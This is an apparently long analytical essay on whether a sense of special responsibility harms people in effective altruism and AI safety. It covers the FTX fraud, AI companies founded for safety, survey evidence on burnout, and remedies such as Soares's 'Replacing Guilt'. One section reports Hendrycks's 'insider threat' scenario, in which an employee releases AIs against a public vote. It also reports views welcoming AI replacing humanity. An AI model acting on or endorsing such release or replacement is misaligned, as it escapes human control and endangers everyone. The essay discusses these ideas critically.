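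Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually get their money back. The judges held that this was no defence, because he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). They had good reason to disregard his confidence, since nearly everyone who borrows money without permission expects to return it.

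Two more of the largest cryptocurrency businesses, Celsius and Terraform, also collapsed in 2022, and the founders of both later pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison. Neither man had any notable connection to EA. The comparison is rough, but a young industry with rising prices, weak accounting and little supervision was evidently producing fraud even where the founders had no plan to save humanity. There is too little evidence for moral licensing, the theory that Bankman-Fried felt his good works had earned him some leeway, for it to add much to the explanation.

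In 2018 a large part of Alameda's staff, many of whom had joined because of EA, quit together over how Sam Bankman-Fried managed risk and treated people. They shared his stated reasons for making money, so their departure is a clear sign that those reasons don't lead everyone to act as he did. The episode also counts against the EA community, because some of its leaders heard the complaints and went on treating him as a hero.

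### The companies that build AI to make it safe

In this case the alleged harm hasn't happened and may never. Critics say that people who feared AI founded companies to build it more carefully than others would, and so started or sped up a race that endangers everybody. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they distrusted Google, and they meant it to be the more careful company. In 2021 some of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic, in large part because they distrusted OpenAI's approach to safety and wanted to be more careful.

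OpenAI's launch announcement said it would try to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a profit. Private emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company are more revealing, because they weren't written for the public. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

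Altman expected plenty of people to work on AI but thought the wrong ones might develop it first, so his argument doesn't depend on the scarcity claim. He was making the same modest personal claim that Sun heard from researchers, but about a whole company. Every founder in the industry can sincerely believe this about their own company, though at most one of them can be running the safest one.

Another example with made-up numbers shows how much the argument depends on a founder's judgement. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one of the existing companies builds superintelligence first, and 10% if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a 25% chance of winning and nothing else changes, its arrival lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. Now suppose the extra competition makes every company hurry, which raises the two risks to 24% and 12%. The overall risk is then 21%,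 slightly higher than it would have been without the careful company. Someone deciding whether to start such a company has to estimate how much it will speed up its rivals, and she has every reason to hope that the effect will be small.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei himself objected to AI company leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the future single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. It is a good objection, but he made it as the head of Anthropic, which is betting that it matters who builds AI. He could reasonably answer that he can bet on Anthropic being somewhat better than the alternative without claiming to be a saviour.

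#### Money and power

Money is the obvious rival explanation. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the motives driving the race include the thought that somebody else will do it otherwise, the desire to make "tons of money", and, for some people, the wish to bring about a new species that replaces humanity. Sun gave a similar list in the interview with Qureshi, and added that the leading companies had spent about five years emphasising the risks to recruit talented people and attract investors. If Sun is right, the belief that AI is dangerous has helped these companies commercially, and they would have had reason to encourage it whether or not their founders shared it.

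A sincere founder and a greedy one do nearly the same things. Advanced AI costs billions of dollars to build, so both raise money, sell products and try to stay ahead. An observer can tell them apart only when they have to give something up. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how the US government barred Anthropic from its contracts in February 2026 because the company wouldn't allow the use of its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Such an expensive refusal is hard to explain by short-term greed, though a reputation for principle also helps a company recruit scarce researchers. OpenAI and others soon offered to do the work instead, which is roughly what people who argue that "somebody else will" would have predicted.

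A desire for power is harder to rule out as a motive than a desire for money. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but a person who cared only about influence could easily keep that promise. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman that they wanted to avoid an AI dictatorship, and that it would be a bad idea to set up the organisation so that Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how it related to his political goals. They knew him well and were asking in private, but they still weren't sure of the answer.

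The test of whether someone wants power is whether they give up control when the mission requires it, but this can be hard to judge. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He would have fought to return whether he wanted power or sincerely believed the board was wrecking humanity's best chance. Wei Dai also raised the difficulty of telling these motives apart.

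Critics in the press often object to who holds power over AI without discussing their motives. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) warned that some of the world's richest men might be deciding the fate of humanity. Newport came closer to accusing AI developers of a god complex. In September 2026 he condemned the way they had pursued a better score on a hacking test as negligent, and suggested they had probably excused it because it served "the far grander goal of summoning a digital God". He added that OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public might also have put it under pressure to do well. He inferred the grander motive from conversations with people connected to the companies, and commercial pressure would explain the same behaviour.

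Agreeing about motives wouldn't settle whether the companies have done harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Google was already investing heavily in 2015. The founding documents show that the people in charge thought their own involvement would make the outcome better, but the two sides disagree about whether it has.

#### Hendrycks and the "insider threat"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a different accusation in September 2026. In Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, the danger comes from people at AI companies who want to do the most good and count the wellbeing of future AIs as part of it. His argument runs like this:

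1. Utilitarianism holds that only the total amount of wellbeing matters, whoever or whatever enjoys it.
2. AIs might one day be capable of far more wellbeing than humans.
3. Many influential people at AI companies, and especially at Anthropic, have roots in EA, which leans utilitarian.
4. They may face a choice between keeping humans safely in control and allowing a future with vastly more wellbeing in it.
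5. Some of them would then accept a risk of human extinction, so the public should regard their influence as a severe "insider threat".

In Hendrycks's example of such a choice, the public votes to limit what AIs can do, and a utilitarian employee who thinks the AIs would govern better might be tempted to release them anyway. He wants the government to block this kind of influence once AI can do most of the research itself and companies depend less on particular employees.

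The third step relies heavily on personal ties. Hendrycks points out that Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky, that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, and that the philosopher who leads the team shaping the character of Anthropic's models was once married to MacAskill. The circle is small, but that doesn't establish what anybody in it would do in the fourth step. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction.

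He relies on estimates from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These are guesses, but such people do exist. Sun told Qureshi about a conversation at a conference with someone whose main worry was that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AI surpassed them. She had met other influential people who didn't care whether humans stay in charge, but she didn't think this was a common view inside the companies.

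Some EAs replied that Hendrycks rejects impartial ethics mainly because he dislikes its conclusions. One of them noted that a slave owner would also have disliked its conclusions about slavery. Hendrycks proposes that we should care about others according to how closely we are connected to them, and the EAs asked whether that would excuse favouring one's own sex or race. These are fair questions about his philosophy, but they barely address his political point that a few employees shouldn't settle the matter for everybody else, whichever theory is correct.

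Hendrycks has also advised xAI, Musk's AI company, which competes with the firms Hendrycks criticises. According to Time, he takes a salary of one dollar a year and holds no shares, so money is an unlikely reason for his criticism.

The employee he fears needs a moral theory that most people reject, a job with access to the models, and enough certainty to act on the theory without asking. She doesn't need to think that she is exceptional or that few people are working on the problem, so his accusation has less to do with a saviour complex than it first appears. Someone with a saviour complex about humanity would oppose her, since that person wants humans to survive. But both are willing to decide for everyone, and the unilateralist's curse applies to both, because only one employee in a thousand has to be certain enough to act.

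### Thousands of members and five cases

People remember these cases because they went wrong. The first four cases probably had fewer than a hundred people at their centre, even if we count everyone who ever belonged to Leverage. By comparison, CEA counted about 10,000 people who were involved in EA more than once in 2025 alone, and that count excludes many people who worry about AI.

If we start with disasters and look at what the people responsible believed, nearly any common belief can seem to be a cause. Suppose that 1,000 of those 10,000 people hold the personal claim, and that ten of the 10,000 do something terrible. If the belief makes no difference, about one of the ten will hold it. But reporters will find that most of the other nine also talked about saving the world, because people in this community often do, so most of the ten cases will seem to show that the belief causes harm.

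Now suppose the belief is dangerous, and six of the ten hold it. Then 0.6% of believers and about 0.04% of everyone else do something terrible, so believers are more than 13 times as likely to do so. That would be a serious reason to stop spreading the belief. But 994 of the 1,000 believers would have done nothing of the kind, so knowing that someone holds the belief would not be grounds for treating her as the next Bankman-Fried. Nobody knows which of these situations is closer to the truth, because nobody has counted the believers.

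The selection of cases can also hide harm. A person who burns out and quietly leaves never becomes a case, and neither does an organisation that wastes three years on a hopeless plan. Agreements not to talk keep other stories from coming out. Successes are left out too, because journalists don't write about the beliefs of a researcher who thinks the world depends on her and does careful work for a decade without incident.

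A fair test would compare organisations that had a crisis with similar ones that didn't. For each group like Leverage, a researcher could pick several others of the same age and size, some with a plan to save the world and some without, such as start-ups whose staff share a house, meditation communities and political campaigns. Readers who didn't know what had happened to each organisation would use its early documents to rate how strongly its members believed that the outcome depended on them. They would also need to note whether members lived together, who supervised whom, how common drugs were and whether people could afford to leave, since any of these might have caused the harm.

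Without a comparison to similar founders who never caused a disaster, even finding the belief in every case is weak evidence that it contributed to the harm. Suppose the founders in all five cases held it strongly. If half of the comparison group did too, five out of five would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If 80% did, which seems quite possible among ambitious people in this community, it would happen about a third of the time.

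The companies need their own comparison group of AI developers that never claimed safety as their reason for building AI. Researchers could compare how long each company tests its models before release, how often it delays a release, and what it does when a safety commitment becomes expensive. The sample would be small, perhaps a dozen companies, and they watch and copy each other. For the communities, researchers would do better to follow newcomers from the start, before anything has gone wrong, and to keep track of those who leave.

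## What the surveys and personal accounts show about wellbeing

If a sense of special responsibility harms people, most of the harm will be less dramatic than a fraud or a shooting, such as poor sleep, guilt on holiday and perhaps leaving for a job they care less about. The evidence consists of surveys that people chose to answer, therapists' impressions of their clients and a few personal accounts. Nobody seems to have followed the same people in these communities for several years.

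### Impact obsession

Two effective altruists, one of them a therapist with clients in the movement, introduced the term "impact obsession" for a pattern they saw in those clients and in themselves. An impact-obsessed person wants to do as much good as possible above all else, and feels worthwhile only when she thinks she is succeeding. She may lose interest in hobbies such as dancing because they won't save anyone, and abandon projects halfway through because something else might do more good.

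Her standards rise whenever she meets them. At first she feels bad because she has no job in the field she thinks matters most. After years of training and applications, she gets one and starts comparing herself with the best tenth of her colleagues. If she joins them, she compares herself with whichever researcher she most admires.

Believing that impact is heavy-tailed makes this worse. In the earlier example of a hundred projects, the average is about 11 units, and someone who judges herself against it has a 99% chance of concluding that she failed, even if she did as well as nearly everyone else.

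Her anxiety can then reduce her impact. She worries that she isn't doing enough, so she sleeps badly, gets less done and has more to worry about. Suppose that each hour of work she loses to worry one week makes her lose another half an hour the next. One lost hour then adds up to two (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each lost hour leads to another 54 minutes lost, the total is ten hours, and if it leads to more than an hour, the weekly losses keep growing until something stops them. The numbers are invented, but they show how one person could quickly get over a setback that ruins another person's month.

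The two EAs don't think everyone who is obsessed with impact needs help. In the healthy form, a person already feels good enough and treats any further good she does as a bonus. In the unhealthy form, she acts out of fear of feeling worthless or guilty without impact. She also dwells on her failures and compares herself with the most successful people instead of typical ones.

Part of this distinction is true by definition, since someone who is content with her impact won't be distressed about it. The part about fear can be tested by asking people about their motives now and seeing later who burns out.

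The two also defend much of the obsession. Critics may take an EA's burnout as evidence against her philosophy, they argue, whereas people just feel sorry for a ballerina who ruins her knees by training too hard. They also argue that someone who constantly thinks about impact is more likely to find unusual opportunities and to work on unfashionable problems, as AI safety was before about 2015. They don't estimate how common either form is.

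Impact obsession doesn't require the personal claim. An impact-obsessed person may be convinced that she makes hardly any difference, and may be upset for that very reason. She can't easily escape her distress by changing careers, as an unsuccessful footballer could, because she still believes the arguments that made impact matter so much to her. A person can also hold the personal claim without being obsessed with impact. A surgeon knows that her patient's life depends on her, but she needn't think she is worthless if the patient dies.

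### Surveys of people who wanted to talk about mental health

In 2018, 303 people answered a survey on mental health in EA. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* reports that 45% had a formal diagnosis of at least one condition and 71% either had a diagnosis or suspected they should. It compares these figures with national rates of mental illness, which it puts at no more than about 25% in the countries where EA has a presence. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because national figures normally count people who have a condition in a given year, whereas the survey asked about any diagnosis a person had ever received. People with a mental illness may also have been more likely to answer.

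Over two weeks, the respondents lost 1,758 hours of work to mental health problems, or about 9% of all the hours they worked or missed. The analysis also compared illness with involvement in EA, using 20 combinations of measures. In 17 of them, the more involved people were slightly healthier, but none of the differences was statistically significant. All 20 used the same 303 people, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 separate studies would be, but they give no sign that more involved people are ill more often.

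*2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports 352 responses to a survey intended only for people who were struggling. The organisers advertised it in Slack channels, Facebook groups and the EA newsletter, and excluded four people who said they weren't struggling. Of the 322 people who said what they could use support with, 66% chose anxiety, 60% depression and 49% burnout. Because respondents were selected this way, the figures can't show how common anxiety is in EA, but they can help someone decide which services to offer.

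*2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* (Jennings and Grossmann, 2023) reports on a survey open to anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity. About 187 people took part, judging by the published percentages. Their average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018. Even so, 58% described their mental health as good or better. The most common complaints were trouble with concentration (55%), productivity (36%) and procrastination (34%).

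Jennings and Grossmann warn that they can't say how common these problems are in EA, because they advertised heavily among people interested in mental health. That recruitment alone may explain the gap in life satisfaction. The complaints are also much like those of other desk workers, though someone who couldn't concentrate because she was worrying about human extinction would have given the same answer as someone who couldn't concentrate for another reason.

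### The 2026 survey of people working on large risks

For a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare, building the EA community and similar problems. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. When asked which psychological difficulties they had experienced in their work, 68% chose trouble switching off, 60% impostor syndrome, 59% burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety or worry. The median respondent chose six difficulties. Just over half (52%) said such difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

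Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. These results are compatible, because a person can feel guilty every weekend without having a clinical disorder. Greenberg says that by burnout respondents may have meant anything from lost motivation to severe stress, so the 59% can't be taken as the share of people too burnt out to function.

With such a small sample, chance alone makes the percentages uncertain. If 80 randomly chosen people had answered, the margin of error on the 45% would be 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 80), or about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 34% to 56%. The margin would be nearly 13 points with 60 respondents and about 9 with 110.

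The formula assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. If half of the people in these fields had considered cutting back or leaving, but were half as likely as everyone else to answer because they were tired of talking about work, only a third of respondents would say they had considered it. If they were twice as likely to answer because the subject interested them, two-thirds would. Either bias would shift the result by about 17 points, and recruiting ten times as many people in the same way wouldn't reduce it.

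Survey results also depend on which answers are listed. The 2021 survey didn't list impostor syndrome, and at most about 2% of respondents wrote it in, even though all of them were included because they were struggling. The 2026 survey listed it, and 60% chose it. Some of that difference may reflect a real change or a different group of people, but people are much more likely to report a problem when somebody names it for them.

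A larger recent survey, Rethink Wellbeing's *How Are EAs Really Doing?*, may eventually help. It covered mental health and productivity and was open to the whole EA community until 15 March 2026. Rethink Wellbeing planned to publish the results in April or May but doesn't seem to have done so yet.

### Whether EA improves or worsens mental health

The general *EA Survey 2022* had many more respondents (3,567, according to its demographic part). Because it covered many subjects, it was less likely to attract mainly people worried about their mental health. Sleegers and Moss (2023) report that 36.8% of respondents thought their experiences with EA had improved their mental health, while 36.0% thought it had stayed about the same. Another 13.6% thought it had become somewhat worse, and 2.8% much worse. The remaining 11% or so gave no clear answer.

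More than twice as many people reported an improvement as a decline. But if everyone answered the question, the 16.4% who reported a decline would be nearly 600 people. A therapist who treated fifty of them could believe that EA was making people ill, while an organiser at a cheerful local group could believe that it was doing them good.

*Positive effects of EA on mental health* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2025), written by three staff members at the Centre for Effective Altruism, concludes that the evidence "lightly points" towards EA being good or neutral for most people. One reason it suggests is that a community gives people friends and a sense of purpose. Another is that members may speak more openly about mental health than people do elsewhere. Choosing one problem can also be a relief because it gives a person permission to stop worrying about the others, which is the opposite of heroic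 responsibility taken literally.

*EA is bad for mental health* argues that EA harms people because of its central ideas. Its author, who writes from a mental health background, thinks introductory material encourages newcomers to do the most good they can, a standard nobody can meet. Students in an online reading group the author joined were already apologising for not doing more, though they were new to the ideas and hadn't started their careers. The author also blames elitism and a habit of choosing careers by expected impact, even when the job would make the person miserable.

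The essay describes plausible ways EA could harm people, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. Some of its claims are also too strong. It says that trying to maximise anything as a way of life is neutral at best, but some people with demanding ideals seem content. Wise and colleagues, as CEA staff, have an interest in good news, but they were open about the weaknesses of their evidence, and a separate research organisation, Rethink Priorities, did the analysis.

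Wise and colleagues partly agree with the essay. They say that being part of EA was bad for some members they have spoken to, and at times for themselves, and they name impact obsession and the pressure of high-stakes work as possible causes. They disagree with the essay mainly about how typical these experiences are.

#### People who left

A survey of current members misses most of the people who left because EA harmed them so badly. In 2022, only 5.1% of respondents thought they probably wouldn't be involved in three years, but people who were already leaving had less reason to fill in the survey.

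An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that for every 70 people still in EA, 30 have left, and that half of those who left say EA damaged their mental health and one in ten say it improved it. Among all 100, about 27% would then report a decline and 29% an improvement, so the large difference in the survey would almost disappear. But people also leave because they have children or lose interest, and some may leave in better health than when they arrived. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require asking people who left.

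The same problem affects Greenberg's survey. It can count people who considered leaving and stayed, but not those who considered it and went.

#### What people can tell about themselves

People may also misjudge how EA has affected them. One reader of Wise and colleagues' article suspected that most people overestimate the benefits of anything they choose to do, and guessed that most smokers think smoking is neutral or good for their mental health. One of the three staff members accepted that the effects might be worse than the survey suggested, but the results still reassured her. Her job involves hearing from members with problems, so she had expected more people to report harm.

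When a reader asked what a normal result would be, Moss said he didn't think there was a good group to compare EA with. The survey suggests that EA doesn't damage most of its members, but it can't show whether EA is better or worse for them than a church, a climate campaign or a hiking club would be.

It also can't show what would have happened to the same people without EA. Many of them first got involved in their early twenties, and some would have become happier or more depressed over the next few years anyway. A conscientious student who never heard of EA might have lain awake worrying about climate change instead.

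#### Those who are most involved

Sleegers and Moss found that highly engaged people were more likely to say EA had improved their mental health, and also more likely to say it had worsened it. Wise and colleagues report that a further analysis by Moss found no significant difference by engagement. Both findings can be true if the second analysis compared averages. Suppose one in ten casual members feels better and one in ten feels worse, while four in ten dedicated members feel better and four in ten feel worse. The average change is zero in both groups, but dedicated members are more likely to be affected in either direction.

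The further analysis also found no significant difference between people who focus on present-day problems, such as poverty, and those who focus on the long-term future, including AI. This is some evidence against the idea that believing the stakes claim is enough to make people unhappy. People who gave more priority to long-term causes also tended to be more satisfied with the community, though the correlation was only moderate (0.25). But these answers date from 2022, and Wise and colleagues suggest that concern about existential risk may have changed things since.

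### Is it worse than being a young academic?

Bene, the participant who likened AI safety to early-career academia, used an AI chatbot to collect figures on academics and compared them with Greenberg's. For example, 45% of Greenberg's respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, and 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving.

The second figure comes from a 2020 survey of more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature. It covers those who had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Greenberg's respondents could also say yes if they had only considered cutting back, which is a much smaller step. If the two samples were equally representative, this would suggest that the academics were doing worse. But respondents to both surveys chose to take part, so unhappy people may be over-represented in both.

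Other comparisons have the same problem. In Greenberg's survey, 60% of respondents chose impostor syndrome from a list, while in a study of 302 Australian doctoral students, 42% had frequent impostor thoughts. Someone who has such thoughts only occasionally would be in the first group but not the second. Similarly, 32% of Greenberg's respondents chose loneliness as a difficulty, while 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area were severely or very severely lonely. The Berlin study also took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people were lonely even if they liked their work.

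The best academic evidence on depression and anxiety comes from a 2021 review by Emily Satinsky and colleagues. They combined 16 studies of depression among doctoral students, covering about 23,000 people, and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms. Their estimate for anxiety was 17%, based on nine studies of about 15,600 students. Results varied widely between studies, so neither figure is a reliable baseline for every university.

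Bene's table set the 24% of doctoral students with symptoms above a clinical threshold beside the 29% of Greenberg's respondents who said they had experienced hopelessness or depression in their work. This makes the two groups look alike, although the figures measure different things. Greenberg's team asked about clinical symptoms separately and found very few people with a likely disorder. On the most comparable measure, people working on large risks may therefore be healthier than doctoral students, though Greenberg didn't give an exact figure in the interview.

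These figures don't show whether AI safety is unusually bad for people, as some who call for special support assume, or is an ordinary stressful job. Even if the rates were identical, the causes could differ.

Climate scientists might be a better comparison for testing whether short contracts explain the distress, because many have secure jobs and also study a danger to the whole world. *Knowing too much alone* draws on a description of climate scientists whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated, while few people around them could discuss it without dismissing it or making it worse. Its author suspects that something similar happens in AI safety, but knew of no study of this. If climate scientists with permanent posts had the same distress, short contracts couldn't be the whole explanation.

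### Feeling chosen and feeling inadequate

Many people in effective altruism and AI safety think they aren't good enough, even though the community is accused of a saviour complex. Believing that the outcome depends on you can make you feel inadequate, because nobody is obviously good enough to be responsible for humanity's survival. A mistake that would only spoil a software engineer's afternoon in an ordinary job can seem like evidence that she is the wrong person for the work if she thinks she was chosen to prevent a catastrophe.

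A person can also feel that the group is special and that she is its weakest member. *EA is bad for mental health* reports that conversations with people who hope to work in AI safety keep returning to whether they have enough raw talent, and that they also worry about taking a place that should have gone to someone cleverer and more committed. This worry is almost the reverse of the personal claim, since it assumes that somebody else would do the job better. It still hurts because the stakes claim implies that people may die if the wrong candidate gets the place.

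One former EA organiser has described how these feelings developed. He joined the movement in 2013 and helped to build some of its main conferences and programmes. He had been convinced by an essay that expressed prices in children's lives. Its writer believed at the time that giving about $800 to charity would save a child, and so equated an $800 laptop with one life. The organiser was young and had little money, but he was good at raising it. He thought he could raise $800 in about the time it took to watch a film, and concluded that watching the film instead would make him a murderer.

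He worked 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends, and gave up art, old friends, phone calls to his mother and the hope of becoming a father. He wanted to become like Elon Musk or, better still, the Terminator, a machine with a single purpose. He looked down on colleagues who cooked elaborate dinners or played video games, and considered himself a real EA because he lay awake thinking about suffering.

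After a couple of years he began to lose energy. He learned that even Musk made time for fun, so he allowed himself films, poetry and dancing, but only to restore his capacity for work. They stopped giving him pleasure. He eventually became severely depressed and suicidal, and spent most of 2018 to 2021 in bed.

His belief that the stakes were so high also cut him off from help. His old friends had drifted away, and his new ones were colleagues whose work he thought was saving lives, so he believed that burdening them with his problems would kill people. He stopped seeing therapists because they treated his altruism as the illness. He lived for a time in a room connected with Leverage Research and tried some of its techniques, which impressed him. But the people there wanted to help him get back to working on the world's biggest problems, the work that had made him ill, and he had come to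 associate recovery with destroying himself again.

He came to think he had made a philosophical mistake in assuming that something outside himself obliged him to help and would make him a bad person if he failed. When he looked for this authority, he couldn't find it, and he realised he had been using guilt to force himself to do something he already wanted to do.

This account shows how the pattern can feel, but it is a poor test of whether perceived specialness causes harm. His reasoning began with poverty and would apply to anyone who can raise $800, so he didn't need to believe that he was uniquely placed to save the world. He concluded that his obligation had no limit. His contempt for less committed colleagues and his wish to be superhuman look more like a saviour complex, but they seem to have followed from the obligation. He suspects that other very dedicated EAs have gone through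 something similar. He may be right, but people whose experiences were good are less likely to write long essays about them.

### Distress without the personal claim

Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told 80,000 Hours that after the early excitement, some clients enter a constant low-level state of emergency. They feel unable to slow down and compulsively check the news for signs of danger. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, written by a psychotherapist, describes problems beyond expecting doom that are highly specific to this group. Therapists can notice patterns that a questionnaire misses, but they mostly see people who are already struggling.

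One newcomer who commented on *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* had found AI safety much less supportive than other technical fields. They felt free to leave because they didn't believe strongly that they would be the one to make AI safe. They thought the same unfriendly community might do more damage to someone who felt they had to stay. If so, the personal claim could harm people by keeping them in places that make them unhappy, even if the claim doesn't make them unhappy by itself.

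But people who don't believe the personal claim can be distressed too. The same discussion mentions people who know about the danger from AI and have no way to help. They accept the stakes claim but are quite sure that nothing depends on them. Rodriguez (2026) notes that some of Greenberg's respondents became less anxious once they started concrete work. This doesn't show that starting work usually helps, because people who became more anxious after starting might have left the field before the survey.

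These experiences suggest that people can be unhappy about AI in two ways, which need different remedies. A person who feels helpless may benefit from even a small task. Telling her that she isn't responsible won't help much, because she already knows that. A person who feels that everything depends on her already has too many tasks, and may benefit from learning that other people can do some of them.

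### Zookeepers, nurses and aid workers

Psychologists and management researchers have studied commitment more carefully in other professions. For a 2009 study, Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed a small group of zookeepers and then surveyed 982 at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Many of the keepers had degrees but earned very little.

Many of the keepers saw their work as a calling. Bunderson and Thompson used that word to mean a place in society that a person feels destined to fill because of her particular gifts or opportunities, which is close to perceived specialness. A keeper might say that she had always been good with animals and that a series of chance events had led her to the zoo.

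Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and important. They also felt a stronger moral duty towards it and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort. They were more suspicious that managers weren't living up to the same duty. Bunderson and Thompson called such work a double-edged sword, because the sense of calling that makes a job meaningful also makes it easier for an employer to exploit the worker.

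The same trade-off could exist in AI safety. A researcher who thinks she was made for this work might enjoy it more than her colleagues do and also accept a worse contract. The EA Survey's finding that the most engaged people report both more benefit and more harm would fit this well. But the zookeeper survey collected data only once, so it can't show whether a calling led keepers to accept sacrifices or whether those who had already sacrificed a lot came to see their work as a calling. Keepers can also see each day that they have fed the animals and cleaned the cages, while people trying to prevent extinction get no such proof.

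Research on passion comes closer to distinguishing healthy from unhealthy impact obsession. In 2003 the psychologist Robert Vallerand and colleagues described harmonious and obsessive passion. With harmonious passion, a person freely chooses an activity she loves, and it fits in with the rest of her life. With obsessive passion, she feels unable to stop, often because her self-esteem or her acceptance by others depends on the activity. A therapist's test for a saviour complex, whether the person can stop helping, would identify obsessive passion.

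Vallerand and colleagues later studied nurses in France and Quebec, and followed the Quebec group for six months. Nurses with more obsessive passion for their work had more conflict between work and the rest of their lives, and those with more conflict were more burnt out. Nurses with more harmonious passion were more satisfied at work and less burnt out. In 2016, Ariane St-Louis, Noémie Carbonneau and Vallerand published a study of people committed to a cause, including volunteers on humanitarian missions. Those with obsessive passion neglected themselves more and had more health problems.

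These studies support the two EAs' claim that the reason for a person's commitment matters as well as its strength. Nurses and aid workers are better comparisons than students playing laboratory games, since their work is demanding and helps people. But no one assigned them to one kind of passion or the other, so exhaustion may cause a nurse to report that she can't stop thinking about work, rather than the reverse. Following her for only six months can't fully rule this out.

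Obsessive passion also differs from believing that you are special. A violinist can practise obsessively without thinking that the world needs her, and the engineer who goes home at six could believe that only she can maintain her software. If obsessive passion causes the harm, persuading people that they are replaceable might not help them. An obsessively committed researcher who learns that others could do her job may only conclude that she has to work harder to deserve it.

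### The question the surveys left out

None of these surveys of EA or AI safety seems to have measured perceived specialness. The full list of questions from 2018 covers diagnoses, working hours, involvement in EA and access to care, but not whether respondents thought an outcome depended on them. Neither the published results from 2021, 2022 and 2023 nor the results Greenberg has described include anything similar. Answers about guilt and impostor syndrome are poor substitutes, since a person can feel guilty about a missed deadline or inadequate in a job she thinks anyone could do.

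A survey could ask separately how far people agree with each of the stakes, scarcity and personal claims, and whether their self-worth depends on their impact. If 40% of those who believe the personal claim had considered leaving, compared with 30% of everyone else, the survey would need about 350 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Greenberg's survey was far too small for this, but the 2022 EA Survey could have done it with a few extra questions, provided that at least one respondent in ten or so believed the personal claim.

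Even a clear link between believing oneself specially important and being unhappy wouldn't show which causes the other. Excessive guilt is a symptom of depression, so a person who becomes depressed for some other reason may start to feel that everything is her fault, including the fate of humanity. The researcher would need to survey the same people again after a year or two, including those who had left. If believers who felt well at the start became unhappy more often than non-believers with similar jobs, that would be the first good evidence that the belief harms people. If people's belief in their own importance grew only after they became unhappy, treating the depression would probably help them more than arguing with them about AI.

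## Ways of keeping the commitment without the sense of a special role

Jeyapragasan doesn't think that everything is his fault, yet he wants EAs to be far more ambitious. If most dedicated people could combine these attitudes, defenders of heroic responsibility could drop the claim that everything is your own fault and lose little, and they would disagree much less with critics like Shah. Several writers in EA and AI safety have proposed ways to combine them.

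### Acting without obligation

The best-known proposal is *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays by Nate Soares, a long-time leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first addresses people who feel a restless guilt about not doing anything important. Soares asks them to set aside everything they think they should do and consider where they would then put their effort. He expects most of them to find that they still care about other people, and that this is enough to motivate them. For example, someone might stay late to fix a safety test because she wants it to work, instead of relying on guilt by telling herself that a good person would stay.

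Soares also suggests what to do with the guilt that remains. *Replacing Guilt*, Matuschak's reader's notes on the series, lists "refinement" as one of the series' tools, which means replacing a vague sense of failure with one specific thing you could have done instead. "I should have done more this week" might become "I could have sent the draft on Tuesday", which you can do next time or decide didn't matter. Most people think of rest as what they get when their obligations are finished. Since work on the world's problems never finishes, Soares recommends treating a sustainable pace as the normal state.

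The evidence for this advice is readers' enthusiasm. *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post* says its writer rarely feels guilty but thinks at least a fifth of the people they know should read the whole series. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading the series changes how people feel or work.

One EA has pointed out that Soares mostly assumes there are no moral obligations beyond what people care about. A person who believes she has real duties can't drop them just because they make her miserable. *Altruistic perfectionism, burnout, and moral demandingness*, based on a talk to an EA group in Salt Lake City, offers a view she could accept more easily, in which actions are only better or worse and there is no line below which a person has failed. For example, if an easy action helps 99 people and a hard one helps 100, the easy one is 99% as good.

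A reader could also follow all of Soares's advice, feel no guilt, and still believe that the outcome depends on her. He tells readers to accept that they may fail but to make no excuses, and he ends the series by saying that only what actually happens will count.

### Pancakes and athletes

Julia Wise writes in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* that she wants to improve the world, but also to enjoy time with her children and be a good spouse and friend. She keeps Sunday morning for making pancakes and Monday morning for work. If she gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, the money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends, and she doesn't ask whether it was the best way to help humanity. She has a separate budget for helping humanity, which she spends as effectively as she can.

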